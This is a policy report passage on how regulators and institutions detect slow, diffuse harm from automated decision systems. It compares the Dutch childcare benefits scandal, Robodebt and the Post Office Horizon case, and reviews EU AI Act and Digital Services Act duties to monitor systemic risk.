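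The editors' own research also affects which incidents appear. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a large group from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that fake videos around an election led him to search older local news from Kosovo, and he warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often incidents occur. Only eight of the 148 fell under public-sector power, civil rights and automated institutional decisions, compared with 27 under scams and fraud.

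Entries can also cover very different numbers of people. One covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake, while another covers a Florida couple whom scammers targeted with a fake picture of their missing puppy. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of the number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Some of the 2025 entries summarised many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

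Both databases inherit the gaps in news coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Mengesha and colleagues add that the databases favour sudden, dramatic events over chronic or diffuse harm.

### Can pooling reveal diffuse harm?

Pooling reports works for diffuse harm when people recognise and report each small part of it, as with the 18 name-matching refusals. But Article 73 would not make ordinary wrongful refusals reportable, so the authority would need complaints or periodic summaries from providers.

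Incident databases often record slow harm only when there is a dated event to report, such as a lawsuit. On 1 December 2026, the OECD monitor recorded a lawsuit in which parents from eight US states accused Google's Gemini tools of eroding students' critical thinking. If the parents are right, the harm built up over months of schoolwork in many classrooms, but the database shows a single incident on one day, and might have shown nothing if nobody had sued. The entry is also weak evidence of harm, because the monitor classified an untested allegation as an incident.

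Nobody would report the decline in benefit appeals described earlier. Many wrongful refusals are discovered only on appeal, so fewer appeals would probably also mean fewer reports of wrongful refusals. System X's ratio could drop from 4 to 1 while more of its mistakes went uncorrected.

The same problem affects databases built from the news. If local papers stop sending reporters to court, journalists will uncover fewer failures in the software that courts use, and the databases will record fewer incidents. The count can therefore fall because systems are safer or because institutions are weaker. To tell the two apart, the authority would need figures that do not depend on anyone complaining, such as the share of all refusals that claimants appeal.

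## How harm from automated public decisions went unseen for years

People may complain for years without effect. Public bodies in the Netherlands, Australia and the United Kingdom used automated systems to help decide who owed them money, and kept pursuing innocent people long after the first warnings. Official inquiries and courts have since reconstructed what happened. Only the Dutch case involved machine learning.

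### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005, Dutch parents have been able to claim a childcare allowance, which a department of the tax administration pays in advance. When the department found an error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, it reclaimed the whole year's allowance, even though the parents had already spent it on childcare. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, calls this the "all or nothing" approach. The poorest parents generally faced the largest demands because they had received the largest allowances.

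The department also used a self-learning model to select suspicious applications for extra checks by staff. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model dates from 2013, and parents it selected had their benefits suspended. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that using nationality was discriminatory.

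Separately, when a fraud team investigated a childcare agency it suspected, the department stopped the allowances of all the agency's customers at once. Senior officials assumed that 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong, but nobody had figures to support this.

Staff could also label a parent malicious or grossly negligent. Parents given this label lost access to an affordable repayment plan, and the state could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. A later random check found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by 2020 standards, sometimes because staff had not properly recorded a reason.

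The first warning came in 2009, when the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, advised the department to reduce the allowance in such cases and assess each one individually, though he said the stricter reading could also be argued. The department chose the stricter reading, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it. In late 2012 officials advised against reclaiming every year's payments in one large case, but changed their advice after another ruling in the department's favour. In March 2017 the department's technical coordinator, Sandra Palmen, recommended compensating one group of parents, and her managers declined. The National Ombudsman publicly made a similar recommendation that August in a report on 232 families.

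Officials treated that group as an isolated case. Ministers saw individual complaints and did not ask how many other parents were in the same position. One ministry made the policy and another carried it out, so each could refer the problem to the other. The department also had a financial reason to continue, because it had received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup the money every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits.

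Members of parliament Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt were among the most prominent campaigners for the families, according to Dutch News' *Renske Leijten* (2020). After questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, the responsible state secretary accepted in June 2019 that the department had wrongly treated the group as potential fraudsters. The Council of State reversed its position in October, and the government introduced proportionate repayments on 25 December 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

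By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 of 69,577 applicants as parents harmed by the scandal, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation. A quick first check had missed about 14,740 parents, whom caseworkers recognised after studying their files and hearing their stories. But the total may be far too high. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not victims. The government had assumed that these parents never received a letter warning them that their allowance would stop, and state secretaries blocked the use of records that could have shown otherwise. The ministry replied that it could not give a number without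 reassessing every file.

The count covers only parents, but on 25 November 2026 a court held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. The MPs van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### Robodebt

From July 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme called Robodebt, which checked the income that people on benefits had to report every fortnight. According to the Australian Computer Society, the department divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If the figures differed, the system automatically raised a debt.

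Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly income was A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. The system would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, when they had earned nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only if income is steady, which is unlikely for people who move in and out of work.

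The Robodebt scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Recipients who disputed a debt therefore had to find payslips that could be years old.

Published totals differ because they count different things. ACS reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

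Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, that averaging did not fit social security law. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry that reported in July 2023. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews benefit decisions, rejected averaging in many cases. The department did not appeal these decisions, but corrected the individual debts and continued averaging. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients could not cite them.

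Oversight bodies did not stop the scheme either. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog's account, says the inquiry severely criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, as a test case reached the Federal Court. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts.

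### Horizon

Horizon was ordinary accounting software that recorded the sales and cash of each British post office from 1999. Its supplier, Fujitsu, helped to run it. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who manage most branches, had to replace any money that seemed to be missing. A bug that recorded one £8,000 transfer four times, for example, could make a branch appear £24,000 short.

The Post Office treated such shortfalls as debts and sometimes as theft. It brought most of the cases itself, as a private prosecutor. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000. Others lost money but were never taken to court. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes harm ranging from liability for small sums to wrongful imprisonment. The total is not yet final. The benefits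 ministry separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and reviews of those cases were unfinished in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

From 2000, subpostmasters reported unexplained shortfalls in their accounts on Horizon, the Post Office's computer system. Many later recalled that the helpline had told them nobody else had the problem. *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories together in 2009, but prosecutions continued for several more years. The inquiry found that senior staff knew the original version of Horizon could make errors (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which subpostmasters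 had no access to. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls.

### The cases compared

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Selected applications for checks | Estimated income and raised debts | Kept branch accounts, which the Post Office used as evidence |
| Technique | Machine learning for selection; officials' rules for repayment | Division by 26 | Ordinary software with bugs |
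| People harmed | 43,753 recognised parents, a disputed figure | 381,000 who repaid money | About 1,000 wrongly prosecuted, and others who covered false shortfalls |
| First warning | 2009, from the State Advocate | Late 2014, from government lawyers | 2000, from subpostmasters |
| Why it had little effect | Court rulings, suspicion of parents, divided responsibility | Officials ignored legal advice and treated tribunal defeats as single cases | The Post Office insisted that its data were accurate |
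| What ended the practice | Press, parliament and a change in case law, December 2019 | Test case, November 2019 | Prosecutions ended by about 2015; High Court ruling in December 2019 |
| Years from first warning to end | 10 | 5 | About 15, or 19 to the ruling |

The cases cannot be ranked by severity from the number of people harmed, because a person who repaid a few hundred dollars counts the same as a person who went to prison.

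### Who found the harm

None of these institutions found and stopped the harm through its own monitoring. Victims complained early, but the institutions answered each complaint separately. Journalists could publish several cases side by side, which made it harder to blame individual carelessness or dishonesty.

Complaints also had more effect once somebody could force the institution to release documents. Palmen, who by February 2026 was the state secretary responsible for compensation, wrote a memo in 2017 that reached the public only in October 2020, after questions from Omtzigt. According to NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021), lower officials had suggested keeping the memo off file so that it would not come up if parliament asked questions later.

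The courts' record is mixed. The Council of State supported the Dutch policy for years, and criminal courts convicted subpostmasters on Horizon's figures. The Australian tribunal recognised the error much earlier, but each decision bound the department only in that case. In the Netherlands, the Central Government Audit Service began its investigation only in September 2019, after the state secretary had accepted that something was wrong.

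People can successfully challenge a system before it has harmed thousands. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of systems that organisations abandoned, includes SyRI, another Dutch program for detecting benefit fraud. Civil rights organisations sued the state, and a court stopped the program because it violated human rights protections.

Some harm produces no recognisable complaints. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student finance agency used simple rules to score more than 350,000 students for possible grant fraud. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the resulting discrimination against students with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for over ten years. Inspected students could not see who else had been inspected. The study tested a tool that groups similar students and looks for groups with unusually many high scores, so that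 an agency could find such a pattern before it has data on anyone's origin.

### Figures the institutions already had

The effects were large enough for simple checks to find. If 94% of the Dutch malice and negligence labels were unjustified throughout the period, an auditor who read ten random files would have had a 98% chance of finding at least eight bad ones. The department already had the files and only needed somebody independent to read them. It could also have counted how often it refused repayment plans on these grounds, and it would have found that it did so in about two-thirds of cases.

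Before launching Robodebt, the department could have tested averaging on people whose fortnightly payslips it already held. After launch, it could have tracked how often a debt shrank or disappeared when the recipient supplied payslips. A high rate would have been a reason to stop sending notices, even to people who had not objected.

Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, which the High Court later used as evidence. The Post Office could have matched that log against disputed shortfalls. Because it installed Horizon branch by branch, it could also have compared shortfalls in branches that had the system with those in branches that did not yet have it.

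An alarm designed to detect deterioration might have missed Robodebt's fault, because its income averaging was wrong from the first day and its error rate could have stayed constant for four years.

### Would the AI Act have applied?

If a public body in the EU introduced each of these systems after the high-risk rules start, the AI Act could apply only to those that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

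The Dutch model learned from examples, so it would count as an AI system. Like the fraud score in the earlier examples, it would very likely be high-risk under point 5(a) of Annex III. The tax administration would be both provider and deployer if it built the model itself.

The most useful indicator to monitor would be the share of correct applications that the model flagged, calculated separately for Dutch citizens and others. The department had nationality on file, so it could have calculated the gap between the two groups. A large gap would probably count as a serious incident, and the tax administration would then have to report itself to the market surveillance authority.

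A reporting duty might not have exposed the harm. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) quotes the chairman of the data protection authority as saying that the tax administration had misled his investigators several times. Such a duty works better when outsiders can check the same figures, for example through complaints to the authority or document requests by an equality body.

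Correcting the model would have left much of the harm in place. Even a perfectly fair model would have referred some parents with missing signatures to staff, who would have reclaimed a year's allowance from them. The fraud team's group actions didn't depend on the model.

Robodebt's purpose, reclaiming benefits, is also listed in point 5(a), but dividing annual income by 26 involves no inference, so the Act would have required neither monitoring nor an incident report. Yet Robodebt affected far more people than the Dutch model. The student finance agency's simple rules would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason.

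Horizon would fall outside both the definition and the list of uses. If the Post Office had added a machine-learning program to pick out suspicious subpostmasters, that program might be high-risk under the Annex III point on employment, which includes monitoring people in work-related relationships. But its provider would monitor the new program, which could work as designed and still flag branches with false shortfalls, because the fault would be in Horizon's accounts.

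A broader definition of AI would cover payroll programs and spreadsheets, most of which are harmless. It might not have stopped Robodebt, since officials had already disregarded the law that applied. Still, the narrow definition gives agencies a reason to choose crude rules over a learned model, even where the rules make more mistakes. A public body could avoid this incentive by tracking wrongful decisions and successful appeals for every automated process, whatever the technique.

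### Technical faults and ignored complaints

The three cases had different causes. Horizon had bugs. Robodebt's software did what the department wanted, but the method was unlawful and gave wrong results. The Dutch model had a discriminatory input, but the harshest consequences came from people's decisions about repayment. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), which analyses the model in detail, stresses that the scandal was much broader than the algorithm.

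The institutions' responses were more alike. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a comparison of disputes over automated systems, lists common reactions to criticism, such as denying responsibility, playing down harm and making limited concessions to gain time. The Dutch response in 2017 fits the last, because the government apologised only to parents whose allowance it had wrongly stopped and left them to apply for damages. In Britain, Post Office chair Nigel Railton has since acknowledged that the organisation did not listen to subpostmasters.

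Better software would have prevented Horizon's false shortfalls. But if the Post Office had taken the first complaints seriously, the same bugs would have led to corrected accounts instead of prison sentences. In all three cases, the accused had to disprove a figure, usually without the records they needed.

The Dutch evidence cannot show how much of the harm the model caused. The 2020 parliamentary inquiry did not cover risk profiles that used nationality, so it emphasized officials and ministers partly because of what it was assigned to examine. A second inquiry examined fraud policy more widely and concluded that all three branches of government had failed to see that they were treating citizens unjustly, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

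### Cases that nobody found

Inquiries also work with hindsight. They can identify the memo that proved right, but they do not show how many similar warnings to the same officials proved wrong. An agency can therefore learn from these cases that the warnings would have taken little effort to check, but not how often an early warning deserves action.

These cases are also unusual because somebody eventually found them. Horizon's victims campaigned for two decades, and Dutch parents had help from persistent members of parliament. Other systems may have caused similar harm to people who paid, gave up or never learned that software was involved. The range of five to 19 years is therefore not an estimate of how long such harm usually lasts, because it excludes cases that are still hidden.

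Even the hidden cases may be easier to find than a slow decline that many systems contribute to, such as the fall in benefit appeals. Robodebt had a name and a responsible department, and its victims had letters demanding a specific sum.

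## Who must look for systemic risks under EU law

If several lawful tools together slowly weaken a court or an agency, no single company may be at fault, so it matters whether anyone has a duty to look for the harm. Two EU laws require companies to look for "systemic risks". The AI Act requires this of developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires it of the largest platforms and search engines, but uses the term for a different set of risks.

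### The AI Act's definition

In the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, the definition of systemic risk at point 65 has four elements:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact must come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
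- The risk must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

The third element is broad enough to include the slow decline of an institution, but the first will usually exclude it. The benefit fraud score is a high-risk system but not a general-purpose model, so the definition does not cover it, however much harm it does. A tribunal's summarising tool might run on a general-purpose model, but if judges using a two-year-old model would be just as likely to stop reading case files, the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

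*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, and makes systemic risk a flexible legal category. This flexibility would let the Commission interpret "society as a whole" broadly later, but for now the phrase gives developers little guidance on what to measure.

### What developers of the most capable models must do

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires these developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

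The Act presumes that a model falls under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the threshold should change as technology does. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the final text in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to limit the duties to risks from the most advanced models. That would concentrate scarce staff on the most dangerous models, but it would also confirm that companies don't have to look for systemic risks from cheaper, older models, which may do much of the routine work in public offices.

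The chapter belongs to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, but a company that stays outside must still meet Article 55 by other means. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
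- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

To identify other risks, a developer first lists those its model could pose, using five broad types and information from research, incidents and its own monitoring. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. For every risk it identifies, it writes scenarios, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must reduce the risk before going ahead.

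After release, the developer must keep gathering information on whether the risks remain acceptable. The code's suggested methods include user feedback, talks with affected people, joint studies with researchers and privacy-protecting analysis of logs. If the developer sells its own products based on the model, it must also monitor the model in those products. Normally, it must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

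This monitoring ends when the developer takes the model off the market. If a tribunal used a new model every year for ten years, there would be ten separate monitoring exercises, and none would have to compare the tenth year with the first.

The reporting deadlines resemble those in Article 73, but the code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then update the authorities at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to FPF, the Commission published a reporting template for these incidents in November 2025.

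### Democracy and society in the code

The code mentions democracy under only one of the four compulsory risks, manipulation, which it describes as strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. This covers a model that persuades voters with targeted lies, but not one that summarises appeals so well that tribunal staff lose the skill of reading case files, because that model doesn't deceive anyone.

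Such a model could still come up in the search for other risks. "Risks to society as a whole" is one of the five broad types, and the examples developers must draw on include democratic processes and concentration of power. The code also lists interactions with other AI systems and the vulnerability of the social environment as possible sources of risk.

The next step is harder to pass because the code, like the definition, requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The code also lists six characteristics that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. Institutional decline has some of them, since it grows with a model's reach, can set off other problems and is hard to reverse. It lacks two others, which are high velocity and the potential for a few actors or events to trigger the harm.

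A conscientious developer could therefore include the decline of tribunals in its assessment, and the code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet assess fully. But the choice is the developer's, and it has little reason to do work that its competitors can skip. The AI Office has some influence over this choice, because signatories must consider relevant information that it publishes or sends them. If it published evidence that tribunals were losing expertise, every signatory would have to consider that evidence when compiling its list of risks.

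### What the largest platforms must do

The DSA's rules on systemic risk apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how capable their AI is. Article 34 requires these companies to assess harm that may arise from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms. This includes negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public security and fundamental rights, including media freedom and pluralism.

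Companies must assess systemic risks every year, and also before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and the companies must publish the assessments and audits. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

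This comes closer than the AI Act to a duty to look for harm to institutions. Suppose a search engine starts to answer questions with AI summaries, and readers stop visiting the local newspaper that supplied the facts. The search company would have to consider how its summaries affect the press. It would not have to examine the newspaper's own use of automated reporting or reporters' absence from hearings, although all three might contribute to the same decline.

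### What the first assessments showed

The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, published its second yearly overview of systemic risks on 1 July, drawing on reports from 23 platforms and two search engines. The Board names generative AI and recommender systems (the software that chooses what users see) as factors that can increase risks to children. It does not judge whether any company complied with the law or identify good practice yet.

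Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* summarised the first overview, from November 2025, and reported that the platforms' management of the risks was generally effective. This is weak evidence of success because the overview relied on the platforms' own data and also did not assess compliance.

*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a more detailed comparison by the advocacy groups Liberties and EPD, found little progress on civic discourse. The groups compared the reports that Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in late 2025 with those of a year earlier (LinkedIn was new to the comparison). The companies still blamed most risks on "bad actors", such as foreign governments spreading disinformation, and rarely examined their own ranking systems or advertising incentives. They treated civic discourse mainly as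 a matter for election periods.

They also published long lists of countermeasures without baselines or measured results. Liberties and EPD rated Meta "very weak" on whether outsiders could check if its measures worked, and Google and LinkedIn "weak". These ratings are the judgement of groups that campaign for stricter rules, but the reports do lack the figures. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether users saw a narrower range of political views in 2025 than in 2024, and a steady decline could go undetected through ten such reports.

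Enforcement has so far given companies a clearer incentive to be transparent than to assess risks well. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million on X, for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern the quality of X's risk assessments, but in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its platform.

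### AI inside platforms and the AI Office's new powers

A chatbot built into a social network can fall under both the DSA and the AI Act. Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, the platform's DSA assessments, countermeasures and audits are the "first point of entry" for assessing such a system. The AI Office, which now supervises AI embedded in the largest platforms, therefore starts from documents the company already had to produce. It may still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

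This avoids duplicate work, but the AI Office also inherits any weaknesses in the platforms' assessments. According to the same recital, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A regulator could therefore have evidence that would help enforce the other law but be unable to share it for that purpose.

For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can now inspect premises, order a company to keep data, demand access to a system and appoint outside experts. It can enforce its orders with penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or up to €500,000 a day for a company with a yearly turnover of €3.65 billion. National authorities can ask the Office to examine a system, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

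These powers have limits that matter for slow harm. The AI Office can open a formal investigation only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the Act, and it would have no such grounds if every tool complied. Its power to impose fines expires five years after a breach, or five years after a continuing breach ends. It has no authority under these rules over AI used in the administration of justice, unless the system is part of a very large platform. If a tribunal bought its summarising tool from the company that made the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the tool.

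The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations of the models themselves work. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and can require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. These are strong powers for finding out what a model can do, but they would reveal much less about what a tribunal has stopped doing since it began using one.

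### Who watches what

| Who | What they must or may examine | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | That system, and its interactions with other AI where relevant | AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 |
| Deployer | Its own use of a system, and for some deployers the effect on fundamental rights | AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 |
| Market surveillance authority | Whether a system complies or presents a risk | AI Act, Articles 74 and 79 |
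| Developer of a model with systemic risk | Risks from that model | AI Act, Article 55 |
| AI Office | General-purpose models, most systems built on a company's own model, and AI in very large platforms | AI Act, Articles 75 and 88 |
| Scientific panel | Whether a general-purpose model poses a risk at EU level | AI Act, Article 90 |
| Very large platform or search engine | Effects of its own service on civic discourse, elections and rights | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 |
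| Auditors and vetted researchers | A platform's compliance, and the risks it creates | DSA, Articles 37 and 40 |
| European Board for Digital Services | The most prominent risks across large platforms, every year | DSA, Article 35(2) |
| Commission | The lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and the whole Act every four years | AI Act, Article 112 |

### Is the combined effect anybody's job?

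Almost every duty in the table concerns one system, one model or one service. Three procedures look as if they might fill the gap.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess how a high-risk system listed in Annex III could affect fundamental rights. They must do this before first using the system, describe who could suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. A benefits agency with a dozen such systems could submit a satisfactory assessment for each, even if together the systems would leave it with no experienced caseworkers. The authority could read the assessments together to look for this problem, but the Act does not require it to. Tools that are not high-risk, such as a program that drafts letters, need no assessment under Article 27, so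 the authority would not see them in its review.

The scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office can send the Office an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert suits a case where one model has a dangerous new ability. But if an expert suspected that twelve products from nine companies were together weakening the tribunals, there would be no single model to name. An alert would be easier to justify if all twelve ran on the same model.

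The Commission's periodic reviews have the widest scope. In the first, published on 22 May 2026, the Commission concluded that the list of high-risk uses needed no immediate changes and that it was too early to judge how the bans were working, according to FPF. It also found a possible gap for systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, and the legislators then banned such systems in the Omnibus. The review could hardly have drawn on monitoring results from high-risk systems, since the rules for them had not started. Future reviews will have more evidence, but the yearly one covers only which uses should be listed as high-risk or banned. The Commission could choose to examine AI's effects on courts or agencies in its first broader evaluations, due in 2028 and 2029.

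Neither the AI Act nor the DSA gives anyone the task of assessing the combined effect of many lawful systems on one institution. Some bodies outside AI law do monitor whole institutions. National audit offices examine agencies, parliaments question ministers, and the Commission's yearly Rule of Law Report covers justice systems and media freedom in each member state. An audit office could already use its general powers to investigate the combined effect of an agency's software. But the bodies that know these institutions best seldom know which AI they use, and the companies and authorities familiar with the AI have no duty to monitor the institutions.

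The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter complained in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" in the AI Office even to follow technical developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the Office's work. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit. In the Omnibus, the legislators promised the AI Office adequate resources but did not require such a unit.

### A proposal for monitoring by governments

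One way to connect the two kinds of knowledge is for governments to collect the data themselves. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose linking three kinds of information:

- Integration: which sectors and regions use AI models, and how heavily. The companies that host the models would usually supply this.
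- Use: what people do with a product, such as screening job applications. Its developer would know.
- Impact: incidents, surveys of affected people, and social or economic statistics.

Each kind of data shows little on its own. Suppose hosting companies reported how much tribunals in each region used their models, and software vendors reported whether staff used them to find documents or to draft decisions. A statistics office could compare these figures with the number of appeals. If appeals fell mainly where tribunals used AI to draft decisions, investigators could examine those tribunals first, although other differences between the regions might explain the pattern.

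Stein and colleagues suggest starting with a few figures and adding more as governments learn which are useful. Companies could provide them voluntarily, as payment firms do for Britain's statistics office, or the law could require them to. Stein and colleagues cite the monitoring of medicines and transport accidents as precedents, but their evidence is mixed. Accident investigation boards sharply reduced deaths only in high-income countries, and reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective action follows.

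Since 2024 the EU has built parts of such a system without linking them. Signatories of the code must tell the AI Office how people have used each model and expect to use it, but need not break this down by sector. Once the high-risk rules apply, public authorities will have to register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database, which could show which agencies use which products. Eurostat surveys businesses about their use of AI, but not courts, schools or government departments. Some developers publish their own figures and decide what to include, as Anthropic has done in its Economic Index since 2025.

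Going further raises serious objections. People type private matters into chatbots, and a government archive of their conversations would be dangerous even if it were first created for a harmless purpose. Stein and colleagues would use conversation logs only with consent and after removing names, but people who know others may read their conversations are not typical users. The privacy objection is much weaker for totals, such as the monthly number of requests from the justice sector.

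Cost is a more practical problem. Companies would have to classify their customers, and governments would need analysts' time, which the AI Office already struggles to find. If industry pays for the monitoring, its quality can suffer, as happened with some studies of medicines after approval. Collecting a few figures and analysing them every year would be more useful than keeping a large archive that nobody reads.

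Companies also regard usage by sector as a trade secret, because it shows competitors where demand is growing. Publishing combined figures for all suppliers after a delay would remove much of this risk, except in markets with only one or two suppliers. Complete secrecy is risky too, because regulators may come to protect the industry's interests if nobody else can check the data they see.

Any such system would miss some use, because an organisation can download an open model and run it on its own computers, where no hosting company counts the requests. Tracking use in public institutions is simpler, because a ministry can require its agencies to record which AI tools they use, for which tasks and since when, whoever made the model. Such a register would contain no conversations and few trade secrets, and it could include letter-drafting programs and other modest tools that the high-risk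 rules leave out. An agency would need to start it before the tools become routine, because few people will remember a decade later when each office began using them.

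## Defining institutional erosion and its possible causes

A ministry with a register of its agencies' AI tools would know where to look for slow decline, but would still need to decide what signs to look for. Suppose it suspects that AI is weakening the benefits tribunal. A rise in appeals would fit that suspicion, because AI might be causing more wrong decisions, but so would a fall, because claimants might have given up. Monitoring cannot test a suspicion that fits every result. The ministry therefore has to name the institution, the ability it expects to decline and how AI would cause the decline, and write down beforehand which results would count against the idea.

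Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that most accounts of catastrophic risk are vague and do not explain step by step how current AI systems could lead to harm. Chin adds that indirect effects often get too little attention, and the decline of an institution is usually an indirect effect.

### What counts as erosion

Social scientists often use "institution" to mean the shared rules, roles and values of a whole field, such as law or journalism, and call an individual court or newspaper an "organisation". *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) uses the terms this way. In everyday speech, people also call a single court or newspaper an institution.

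An institution and the organisations within it can decline separately. Journalism would decline if every newspaper stopped checking facts, even if they all survived and made more money. It would not decline if one town's newspaper closed while reporters elsewhere went on checking facts and printing corrections. A monitor has to collect its evidence from organisations, because they have the staff and the records, but it needs evidence from several before it can conclude anything about the institution.

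*Institutional erosion* is a lasting decline in an institution's ability to perform its function, answer for its decisions or keep its legitimacy. An institution has legitimacy if people accept its authority even when a decision goes against them. Three other changes can look like erosion:

- Reform openly changes what an organisation does. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of the March of Dimes, an American charity that set out to defeat polio and turned to birth defects and infant mortality once a vaccine had succeeded. Anyone who measured only its work on polio would have recorded a collapse.
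- Replacement moves a function elsewhere. If an online service takes over small claims from the local courts, decides them equally well and allows appeals, the courts lose work but the public loses nothing.
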